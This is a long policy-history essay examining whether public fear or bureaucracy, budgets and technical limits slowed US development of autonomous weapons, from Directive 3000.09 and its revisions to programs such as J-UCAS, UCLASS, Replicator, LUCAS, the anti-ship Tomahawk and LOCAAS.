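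Human Rights Watch's first report on killer robots, *Losing Humanity*, cannot have caused the Pentagon's directive. It was published on November 19, 2012, two days before the deputy secretary of defense issued the directive, and Pentagon offices comment on a draft directive for months before anyone signs it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in April 2013, five months after the directive.

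The military had begun working on the question well before the campaign. The Air Force acknowledged in a 2009 plan for uncrewed aircraft that political and military leaders would have to settle legal and ethical questions before machines could make lethal decisions. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon policy official, led the working group that drafted the directive. Drafters who wanted to calm the public would have had some reason not to admit it, so the directive's text is better evidence of their motives than their recollections.

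The directive's stated purpose is to prevent accidents. A Federation of American Scientists note, published the week after the directive came out, quoted its aim of reducing failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The listed causes of failure include human error, software mistakes, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks. Engineers and commanders have their own reasons to worry about these, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may attack nearby soldiers on its own side.

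The line between exempt and reviewed weapons also fits a fear of accidents better than a fear of robots that kill people. The Harpy attacks enemy radars, and few voters worry about the safety of radars. It can circle for up to nine hours waiting for a radar's signals, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An American Harpy would still need senior review, because the exemptions for lethal weapons that choose their own targets cover only defense. A mistake by a weapon that roams over enemy territory for nine hours is harder to contain than a mistake by a gun beside its operator.

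Some parts of the directive seem to respond to moral unease. A supervised weapon that defends a base loses its exemption from senior review if it can select people as targets, though technical caution could also explain that rule, because people are hard to recognize. The 2023 version also gives the Pentagon's public affairs chief a role in guidance on how to talk about these weapons, so officials knew the subject was sensitive. But if they had mainly wanted to calm the public, they would probably have promised a human decision before every shot, which the directive does not do.

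### Did it slow anything?

By 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review. In the 2022 CSIS article, the analyst Gregory Allen wrote that no Pentagon organization "has even tried", and offered this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was.

It is weaker evidence than he suggested. People might not apply for a permit because it is too hard to get, because they think the activity is illegal, or because they have nothing to build.

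The rule put people off developing autonomous weapons. Getting signatures from the second-ranking officer in the armed forces and three under secretaries takes time that a program manager may not have. Allen also worried that the approval process, already a formidable barrier, could become insurmountable if every software update or retrained model needed a new review. Programs deterred this way would not submit proposals that could be rejected. They would instead build semi-autonomous weapons that could have been given more autonomy. The Altius may be one, though technical limits could also explain why it isn't more autonomous.

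The stronger objection is that the United States was already avoiding such weapons before the 2012 directive. The Air Force gave up LOCAAS, a munition designed to hunt for vehicles, in 2005. Israel had the Harpy in the early 1990s, but the American services did without a similar weapon for some twenty years. Their reasons probably still applied after 2012.

Weapons exempt from the directive's senior review did not move quickly either. A supervised gun that shoots down drones around a staffed base needs no such review. Yet *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo as an attempt to reform the department's "historically lengthy approval processes" for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Not all of these weapons choose their own targets, but the Pentagon's approvals were evidently slow even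 without the directive.

**People misread the directive.** In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Allen called him "simply wrong". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Pentagon policy, and the directive exempts the kind of weapons Pelini was responsible for. If he acted on his belief, the misreading slowed work on some of the least controversial autonomous weapons.

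Allen's other example is General Mike Murray, then the four-star head of Army Futures Command, which develops the Army's future weapons. In April 2021 Murray said that a person had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another human, and that he thought this was well within current policy. He was mistaken about the policy. But he was also giving his own view, which he might have kept even if someone had corrected him about the directive, so his statement is better evidence of a professional norm than of a misunderstanding.

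Public fear may have had some of its effect by encouraging this misreading. Officials tend to reassure people by saying that a human will always decide. In 2019 the Army answered an outcry over ATLAS, its program to automate parts of tank gunnery, partly by citing the directive. CNN reported in 2026 that Hegseth had told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." Politicians offer similar assurances. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article by an Army judge advocate, cites a congressman who called for "a very strong human in the loop". A colonel who heard such statements often enough could easily mistake the reassurance for a rule. This is a guess about where Pelini got the idea, and he may have heard it from other officers.

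There may have been no weapons to submit for senior review, which begins only when a weapon is ready for formal development. This fits General Paul Selva's opinion in 2016 that the existing robots were not very good, and the Congressional Research Service's description of lethal autonomous weapons, as late as March 2026, as not yet in widespread development.

Immature technology is the best explanation for the absence of autonomous weapons that target people, and probably for most of the empty record before 2022. It does not explain why the United States had no equivalent of the Harpy, since radars emit radio signals and the Israelis had worked out how to target them decades earlier. The likelier reason is that no service much wanted one. Pelini's mistake could have delayed counter-drone weapons, but nobody has shown by how much. The possibility that the review itself acted as a deterrent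 is the hardest explanation to test, and the weapons whose absence it might explain were already missing before the review existed.

### The reissue in 2023

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose experiments showed how much Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context, moved to the Pentagon and ran the office responsible for the directive. Officials rewrote it partly to clear up confusion. Horowitz told an interviewer in 2022 that the policy's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

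Allen had asked for a diagram showing which weapons needed review, and the new text includes a flow chart. He had also asked how the Pentagon would treat retrained models. The new text requires another review only when changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take the weapon substantially outside what officials approved. A new working group advises programs on whether they need a review and helps them find problems early. The drafters also added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Allen had wanted a definition of "AI-enabled", but the drafters did not add one.

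None of this made the review much easier. The vice chairman replaced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs among the signatories, and the Pentagon had split the old acquisition job between two under secretaries. The number of conditions, counting both stages, rose from 11 in 2012 to 14, partly because of the AI principles.

If misreading had been the main obstacle, proposals should have started to arrive once the Pentagon had explained the rule in the reissue. The Pentagon does not say whether they have. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found it still "largely unforthcoming". Allen's finding that nobody had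 tried therefore holds for 2022 but cannot be assumed to hold for later years.

Congress may know more than the public, because the defense act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report annually to the congressional defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Confusion about the directive persisted after the 2023 reissue, even inside the department. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive did not require a human in the loop either before or after the reissue.

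### The rewriting ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In January, Hegseth had ordered that AI companies selling to the department accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observed that this implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

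In the memorandum, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He does not cite public fear as a cause. A president has an obvious motive to blame his predecessors and is unlikely to tell voters that their own worries were the obstacle. Still, an administration that wanted to override a nervous public would have found it convenient to mock its fears, so the omission is some evidence that fear did not cause the delays.

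The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. The Pentagon had not published the update, which was meant to remove delays, by late September, and apparently still had not by early December. Under the defense act for fiscal 2024, the department must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of a revision even if the public does not.

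Opponents of a hasty update worry about accidents as well as about machines that kill. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Gallego 2026). He warned that American forces could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an incident, and that an adversary might provoke one by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too fast. He also argued to NOTUS on moral grounds that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Horowitz, whose own work was up for revision, was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first.

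The Pentagon has also revised its joint targeting doctrine, which is less well known than the directive. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the department approved the new version in April without publishing it. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The revision would have AI start some steps in handling targets while a human supervises. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and a representative of the Joint Chiefs said the revision had taken several years. That would mean work began before Trump's second term, when the public was no more supportive of the idea.

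Doctrine governs how staffs plan attacks, and the directive governs weapons, so neither may cover software that proposes hundreds of targets for people to approve. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues for treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Similarly, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

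### The Senate's proposed rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version of the bill on June 10, five days after Trump signed his memorandum. The committee took most of its text on autonomous weapons from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The text would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out more of what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The senior review would become a legal requirement, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The text would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

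The supervision rule in the Senate draft could restrict autonomous weapons more than anything in the directive, which lets officials approve a weapon that no operator can call back. If the rule means that an operator must always have a working link to the weapon, it would remove the main military reason for autonomy, which is that the weapon still works when the enemy jams the radio. The rule would change much less if it accepted a timer or a boundary as a way of stopping the weapon. The committee does not appear to want fewer of these weapons, since in the same draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposes a command for robotic and autonomous systems, an idea Hegseth took up in September with Autonomous Warfare Command.

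Supporters of a law argue that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress, a point an expert made to Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, made a moral argument: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Her view is close to what majorities tell pollsters, a sign that public unease can reach legislation. But that unease reached the committee's draft in 2026, about fourteen years after the directive, so its effect on legislation cannot explain why the weapons were slow to arrive before then.

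The draft might still slow future autonomous weapons by requiring the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that they work as expected against a capable enemy. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passes both the new duty and the cut, weapons could be delayed because the office has too few testers.

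## Budgets, mandates and purchases

A weapon that satisfies every rule still won't be fielded if nobody pays for it. Congress, the defense secretary's staff and the services can each withhold money, and they usually give a written reason when they do. Legislators are the most likely of the three to act on public fear because they face the voters, but in 2000 they asked for far more uncrewed weapons than the armed forces had planned to buy.

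### The one-third goals

In section 220 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, the U.S. Congress set the armed forces the goal of making a third of their "deep strike" aircraft, which attack far inside enemy territory, uncrewed by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. The idea came from John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The committee said it had added $246.3 million to speed up the technology (Senate Armed Services Committee 2000), and the final act reserved $100 million of DARPA's money for demonstrations.

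Senator Warner argued mainly from public feeling. In an interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he contrasted the deaths in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam with the Kosovo campaign, in which no American died in combat, and concluded that the country would never again accept losses on the old scale. "The driving force is the culture in our country today," he said. The public fear that influenced him was of American casualties, and it led him to favor military robots.

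Warner and his allies expected resistance from pilots. According to Government Executive, they were assuring pilots that there would always be a place for them in the sky, and the committee's staff director told Air Force leaders that the plan would make crewed aircraft safer and deadlier. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had told Warner that the Air Force once resisted stealth technology only because DARPA had it and the Air Force did not.

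The goals are weaker evidence against the fear explanation than they first appear. Nobody faced a penalty for missing them, and a senator can vote for a distant goal without political risk. Congress asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a bomber flown by a pilot on the ground would have counted. But the definitions in the same section also covered "autonomous" systems, and Congress set no conditions about human control. Legislators who expected voters to panic at the word "autonomous" would probably have left it out.

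Whether the armed forces met the goals depends on what one counts. Congress defined the deep-strike fleet as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for fiscal 2010, plus at least 30 uncrewed combat aircraft that could get through working air defenses. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008, which left 20 B-2s and no uncrewed aircraft of the required kind, so the uncrewed share of the fleet was zero. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) lists two Navy combat drones, marked "Demonstration Only".

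For the ground goal, Congress counted only vehicles that the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, a program to build a linked family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the crewed ones in 2009, saying they did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The cancellation was part of a round of cuts to conventional warfare programs, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Defense: FY2010 Authorization and Appropriations*. The Army dropped the larger uncrewed vehicles by 2011, so the fleet that Congress had meant to measure never existed.

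| Counting rule | Uncrewed | Crewed | Uncrewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-strike fleet as Congress defined it, 2010 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| The same, with the Navy's two demonstrators | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Predators, Reapers and Gray Eagles against all crewed aircraft | 241 | 10,767 | 2% |
| All Pentagon aircraft | 7,494 | 10,767 | 41% |
| Ground vehicles as Congress defined them, 2015 | 0 | 0 | None to calculate |

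The totals in the fourth row come from a press summary of the Congressional Research Service's report that Lawfare reproduced. Crewed aircraft had made up 95 percent of the fleet in 2005, according to Aviation Week's *CRS: UAVs Make Up 41% of DOD Aircraft*. The totals overstate progress toward the goal, however, because 5,346 of the uncrewed aircraft were Ravens, small camera drones that soldiers launch by hand. The Predator, the Reaper and the Army's Gray Eagle could all fire missiles, but none could survive modern air defenses.

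Congress pushed the Pentagon toward uncrewed systems for years. In 1996 the House Armed Services Committee backed a measure ordering the Pentagon to arm two surveillance drones, the Predator and the Hunter, and the Pentagon opposed it. In 2006 the Senate committee proposed that the Pentagon prefer uncrewed systems in new programs. *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a Military.com article, quotes the draft, which would have required anyone developing a new crewed system to certify first that an uncrewed one could not do the job. Congress's complaints about drones in this period were mostly about duplication between the services and slow buying.

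In 2000, Philip Condit, who then ran Boeing, thought engineers could develop uncrewed bombers and tanks without much difficulty, but he doubted that the Pentagon could afford them in quantity while it was also paying for the F-22, the Navy's new F/A-18s and the Joint Strike Fighter. Twelve years later, the Pentagon still spent 92 percent of its aircraft purchasing money on crewed aircraft.

### The joint combat drone

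Meeting the 2010 goal would have required a new kind of aircraft, a stealthy drone for bombing defended targets. The Air Force and the Navy had each begun work on one with DARPA by 1999. On the last day of 2002, the defense secretary's office ordered the services to merge the two efforts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015). The merged effort became the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program, or J-UCAS.

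The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described a $5 billion J-UCAS plan in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006). The program would build six large demonstrators and begin assessing them in 2007, and each service would decide in 2010 whether to start developing a version to buy. Congress wanted a third of the fleet uncrewed that year, so J-UCAS could not have met the goal even if it had stayed on schedule.

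In December 2004 the defense secretary's office cut $1.1 billion from the program and moved its leadership from DARPA to the Air Force. These changes added about 19 months to the schedule and pushed the decision to fiscal 2012. GAO gave no reason for the cut, but the same round of budget decisions took far more from the F-22, a crewed fighter that the Air Force badly wanted, so officials looking for savings had not singled out the uncrewed program.

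The Pentagon's strategy review of February 2006 then ended the joint program. The Air Force was to pursue a new long-range bomber, and the Navy was to develop a drone that could fly from aircraft carriers. The Congressional Research Service (2006) recorded a request of $239 million for the Navy's version in fiscal 2007. In the same review, officials set a goal that about 45 percent of the future long-range strike force be uncrewed, which suggests that public dislike of armed robots was not what ended the program.

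GAO's auditors worried that the services would now give up the advantages of working together "for parochial reasons". One advantage was DARPA's shared operating system, which let groups of uncrewed aircraft coordinate and act without human input. GAO presented this autonomy to the Senate committee as a benefit.

The same audit compares the Predator with the Global Hawk, a large drone that carries cameras and radar but no weapons. Few people could have found the Global Hawk frightening, yet its program was in far worse shape than that of the Predator, which by then had been killing people for more than four years. The Air Force had started producing a bigger Global Hawk before its technology was ready, and within a year engineers had made more than 2,000 changes to a set of 1,400 drawings. The cost of each aircraft rose 75 percent and the planned number fell 19 percent. The Predator's managers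 kept to modest upgrades and had a panel of senior officers to turn down extra requests, so its delays and cost growth were fairly small. How leaders ran these two programs mattered much more than how alarming the aircraft were.

### The strike drone that became a tanker

The Navy's share of J-UCAS produced the X-47B, a tailless jet about the size of a fighter. Software flew it, and an operator gave high-level commands instead of steering. In July 2013 it landed twice in one day on the aircraft carrier *George H. W. Bush*. Carrier landings are among the hardest things Navy pilots have to do. On a third approach that day, it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield ashore. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration.

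The Navy was open about the aircraft and invited reporters to watch it. In January 2014, more than a year after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus wrote publicly that the goal was "an autonomous aircraft capable of precision strike in a contested environment", a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes. Mabus either did not expect an outcry or did not mind one.

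But the aircraft the Navy planned to buy, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) drone, had already become less ambitious. In June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the panel of senior officers that approves what the services ask for, had endorsed a drone that could survive in defended airspace, gather intelligence and strike. On December 19, 2012, the council instead favored surveillance in undefended airspace.

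The recorded reason for the reduced strike role is money. Dyke Weatherington, who oversaw uncrewed aircraft at the Pentagon, said it was "born of fiscal realities". The council made affordability the program's top priority and set a limit of $150 million on the aircraft needed to keep watch continuously at a distance of 600 nautical miles. Someone who favors the fear explanation could point to the date, which fell four weeks after the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 and a month after Human Rights Watch published its first report on killer robots.

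Officials can cite cost to hide another motive, so the missions they kept are better evidence than the reason they gave. They dropped attacks on air defenses, a mission few members of the public had ever thought about. The new plan kept a light strike role in undefended airspace and listed counterterrorism as a mission for the first time. In 2013, drone strikes on suspected terrorists were the American military's most controversial use of uncrewed aircraft. Officials trying to avoid public anger would have left out counterterrorism and kept the attacks on air defenses.

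The program still had money. In its fiscal 2015 budget documents, the U.S. Navy requested $403 million for that year and planned about $2.7 billion over five years. But people in the Pentagon disagreed about the aircraft's job. Some wanted mainly a surveillance drone, and others wanted a bomber that could fight through enemy defenses. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* warned in May 2015 that a bomber could be more demanding and more expensive. Four companies had already drawn up preliminary designs focused on surveillance, so choosing the bomber would probably have meant reworking them. GAO later reported that the dispute delayed the main contract by about three years, from 2014 to 2017.

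Members of Congress also joined the debate over UCLASS, and the most prominent wanted a more lethal aircraft. In March 2015 Senator John McCain, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the defense secretary to build a drone that could strike deep inside defended territory. If elected politicians affected the program, they added to its delay by demanding more combat capability.

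In early 2016 the Navy settled the argument by making the aircraft a tanker that would refuel crewed fighters in flight. According to Roll Call's *GAO: Navy UCLASS Mission Change Moves Contract Award to 2018* (2016), the change cut planned development costs from about $3 billion to $2 billion, and contractors had to submit new proposals. Robert Work, by then deputy defense secretary, had co-written a 2008 study arguing for a carrier-based combat drone, so the program had a senior supporter.

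The tanker also suited the Navy's pilots. Fighters had been refueling each other, which wore out expensive aircraft on a dull job, and the new drone would do that job while people kept the bombing. This fits the organizational explanation, but no document shows that pilots' interests decided the matter, and a cheaper, simpler aircraft would have appealed to budget officials anyway. The technology had passed its most visible test, a landing, in 2013, but nobody had shown that the X-47B or anything like it could find and hit targets in defended airspace without help.

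### Thousands promised, hundreds delivered

By 2023 the Pentagon's concern had shifted from whether drones could replace its bombers to how many it could field. On August 28, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon secured about $500 million for the first year and requested about the same amount for the second.

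Hicks had promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but the Pentagon had received only hundreds when the deadline passed. That was less than half of what she had promised, even if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds" means 999.

Officials named several causes. Replicator had little money, so the services had to pay for much of the effort out of budgets they had already promised to other things. To move quickly, Pentagon leaders picked systems that the services were already buying, such as the Switchblade 600, which tied them to existing contracts and to what the factories could make. Responsibility was also split, because the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, ran the effort but did not control the services' purchasing offices. Journalists also reported technical problems, including unreliable drones and difficulty finding software that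 could control large numbers of drones from different makers.

Public fear was not among the reasons for Replicator's shortfall. No one reported that the senior review under Directive 3000.09 had held up a Replicator weapon, though the department had said that its systems would comply with the directive. Hicks had put the word "autonomous" at the center of a public speech, and Congress complained mainly that the Pentagon would not tell it enough about what it was buying. The Pentagon did not say how many Replicator systems, if any, could choose their own targets, so the shortfall is weak evidence of how officials would have treated such a weapon. It does show that the buying system could miss a deadline by a wide margin even when leaders were in favor and there was little or no public resistance.

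Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives a more ordinary example of the same slowness. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013, piloted one in 2017, made it official in 2022 and replaced it in 2025. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups, from technical problems and cultural inertia to testing and oversight. His example of cultural inertia is the Army's long failure to routinely fly helicopters and drones together. Public fear is not one of the eight groups, though it could act through two of them, political obstacles and oversight constraints.

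### A drone that arrived quickly

The Pentagon can move fast, as it did with the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). LUCAS is a one-way attack drone modeled on Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukraine by the thousand. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, makes it for about $35,000 each. The Pentagon displayed the drone in July 2025, and by December US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a squadron of them. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on February 28, 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, less than a year after the Pentagon contracted for it.

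LUCAS had advantages that Replicator's drones did not. The company had already been building a copy of the Shahed as a practice target for air defense crews, so much of the engineering was done. A single command wanted the drone for use in one region against an enemy it expected to fight. The drone also needs much simpler software than a weapon that has to recognize a tank, since it can fly to coordinates a person has chosen. Based on public evidence, it is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

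That makes LUCAS a good test of the buying system but a poor test of whether public fear holds back weapons that choose their own targets. Public opinion about military robots and most of the laws were much the same for Replicator and LUCAS. The programs differed in how simple the product was and how badly a commander wanted it.

### One headquarters for drones

Hegseth has tried to make that kind of speed normal. In July 2025 he loosened the rules on small drones, letting field commanders buy them directly and treating the cheapest as ammunition that units expect to use up. Later that year the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office tied to US Special Operations Command, took over Replicator's work. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that on July 1, 2026, Hegseth ordered a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, covering both attack drones and defenses against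 them.

Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, goes further. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment much as the Army or Navy does instead of asking them to buy it. Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth also announced new military specialties so that people who operate robots can make a career of it.

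A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In a November 30 memo that Vincent obtained, they promised to discuss the new buying powers with Congress by the end of December and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. They want the command working by October 1, 2027. They wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

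Pentagon leaders are changing who controls money, who is in charge and how people win promotion, which is some evidence of what they think went wrong. They could be mistaken, and a defense secretary has reasons to prefer a diagnosis that calls for a large new headquarters. But Hegseth did not blame public fear in the speech as Vincent reported it, and neither did Trump in his June memorandum. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt.

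### Did spending rise because fear fell?

American spending on uncrewed military systems has risen steeply twice, first in the 2000s. The Congressional Research Service puts spending on uncrewed aircraft at $284 million in fiscal 2000 and $3.3 billion in fiscal 2010, growth of roughly 28 percent a year. Demand from commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan was almost unlimited, and urgent wartime funds let them bypass the usual buying process. Nobody measured opinion on autonomous weapons in those years, but wartime demand and funding can explain the increase without a change in public attitudes toward robots.

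The second rise began in the 2020s and appears in the Pentagon's budget requests, though their categories changed so often that the figures do not form a consistent series.

| Fiscal year | What the Pentagon counted | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Uncrewed and autonomous systems | $3.7 billion |
| 2021 | Autonomy | $1.7 billion |
| 2026 | Autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion |
| 2027 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | About $54 billion |

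Requests appear to fall from 2020 to 2021 because the 2021 category is narrower. The 2026 figure includes many systems that are uncrewed but not autonomous, and $9.4 billion of the total is for aircraft, including remotely piloted ones. The 2027 figure is for a single office, whose budget the year before was about $226 million. Almost all of the 2027 money depended on a separate spending bill, so the figure is a better guide to what the administration wanted than to what the office would receive. Comparable totals for fiscal 2022 to 2025 are hard to assemble because the Pentagon spread the work over many budget lines. Even with generous allowances for these problems, requests grew several times over.

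Public opposition did not fall as budgets rose, and the highest figure in the American polls came in March 2026. A few weeks later, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was still in the news, the administration published its request for $54 billion. The timing suggests that fear had not been holding the budget down.

The threats and the leaders changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that cheap drones could destroy tanks and ships. China was building up for a possible war over Taiwan, and Iran and its allies were firing drones at American forces and ships. Hicks designed Replicator with China in mind, and Hegseth cited advances in drone warfare and AI targeting as reasons for his new command. The growth started under a Democratic administration and sped up under a Republican one, so the change of president may explain why it sped up but not why it started.

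Budget figures cannot show whether war overrode a lasting public fear or the services' own habits, because spending would look the same in either case. But if fear did restrain these programs, it was at most a weak restraint, since it gave way whenever officials saw a serious enemy.

A more basic problem with budget evidence is that a line for "autonomy" may pay for a drone that lands itself, a boat that avoids collisions or a munition that chooses which tank to attack. The public objects to the munition, but the Pentagon does not publish its total spending on such weapons. Its overall drone purchases could rise twentyfold while it kept that capability switched off.

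## Histories of weapons built to choose their own targets

Unlike budget totals, program histories can sometimes explain why an air force bought one weapon that picks its own targets and dropped another, because officers and manufacturers usually gave reasons. The histories also cover weapons that engineers were building long before anyone campaigned against them.

Most of these weapons recognized targets in the same basic way. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes software that compares sensor data with a stored library of approved targets, such as a type of ship or missile launcher. The weapon attacks only what matches. Designers also limited how large an area a weapon could search and for how long. A good library keeps the weapon from mistaking a civilian vehicle, such as a bus, for a tank, and a small search area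 reduces the number of civilian vehicles it encounters.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The U.S. Navy first developed the Tomahawk cruise missile in the 1970s to sink ships far beyond the horizon. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2016), the anti-ship version entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, with a 1,000-pound warhead and a range of several hundred miles. The crew fired it toward an enemy ship's estimated position. If the missile found nothing there, it flew a search pattern and scanned the sea with its radar.

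The Navy's difficulty was that a target ship could move before a missile reached it. If a cruiser fired at a ship 250 nautical miles away using an hour-old report, a missile flying at about three-quarters of the speed of sound would take about half an hour to arrive. By then, a target moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of its reported position, an area of more than 6,000 square nautical miles. In a busy sea, that area would also contain merchant ships.

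Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on a naval history blog that draws on the historian Norman Friedman, describes how engineers tried to make the missile hit the intended ship. They added a receiver that detected the target's radar signals, which worked only if the target was transmitting. In one simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles (12 percent) hit the intended ship, far below the Navy's goal of 90 percent. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing.

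No one ever fired the missile in combat. After the Cold War the Navy converted its stock to attack targets on land, beginning in 1994 according to *RGM-109 Tomahawk*, a page on the enthusiasts' website Seaforces Online. The Naval Institute likewise attributes the missile's short life to the fleet's inability at the time to identify and target distant ships. The Soviet navy, the missile's main intended target, was also disappearing.

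By the Navy's own standard, the missile would have failed even if every stray one in the simulation had hit an enemy and none had hit a neutral ship, so that failure did not depend on a moral objection to letting the missile choose its target. The Navy also kept the Harpoon, a shorter-range anti-ship missile with similar guidance. A Harpoon spends less time in flight, so its target has less time to move.

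### LOCAAS

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) came closer to the popular idea of a killer robot because it searched for targets on land. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before aircraft could find them. The U.S. Air Force responded with LOCAAS, a small winged munition that could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any vehicle that matched one in its library. It used laser radar to measure the shapes of objects on the ground.

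Early results were good. In the third flight of an unpowered version, the munition picked out a Scud missile launcher from a group of tanks. The manufacturer told Warwick of the aviation magazine Flight International that the munition would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. The Air Force wanted to pay only $30,000 apiece. FlightGlobal reported that production could begin by 2004.

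The Air Force did not want LOCAAS to find and attack targets without human involvement. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* called it the service's top priority in armament development, but added that its future might depend on putting a person in the loop. Lockheed Martin tested such a version in Florida on October 21, 2005. The munition flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, and *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005) quotes a company vice president saying that the test had demonstrated operator involvement and a successful change of course. The program ended around that time. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records the cancellation but gives no reason.

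Work writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of LOCAAS hitting something unintended was too high, especially if the munition searched a larger area or for longer. A radio link to an operator would have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. A 2007 history of guided weapons from CSBA, a Washington think tank, had listed the lack of a jammable link as one of the munition's attractions.

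Work's account is plausible but second-hand. He was at a think tank when the program ended and wrote about it some sixteen years later. The story also supported his argument that the Pentagon could be trusted with autonomous weapons, because he used LOCAAS as an example of its willingness to give one up. Still, the concern appears in the program's own material. A briefing slide reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs* warned that limits on collateral damage would require precise aim and robust automatic target recognition, meaning software that detects and classifies targets in sensor data.

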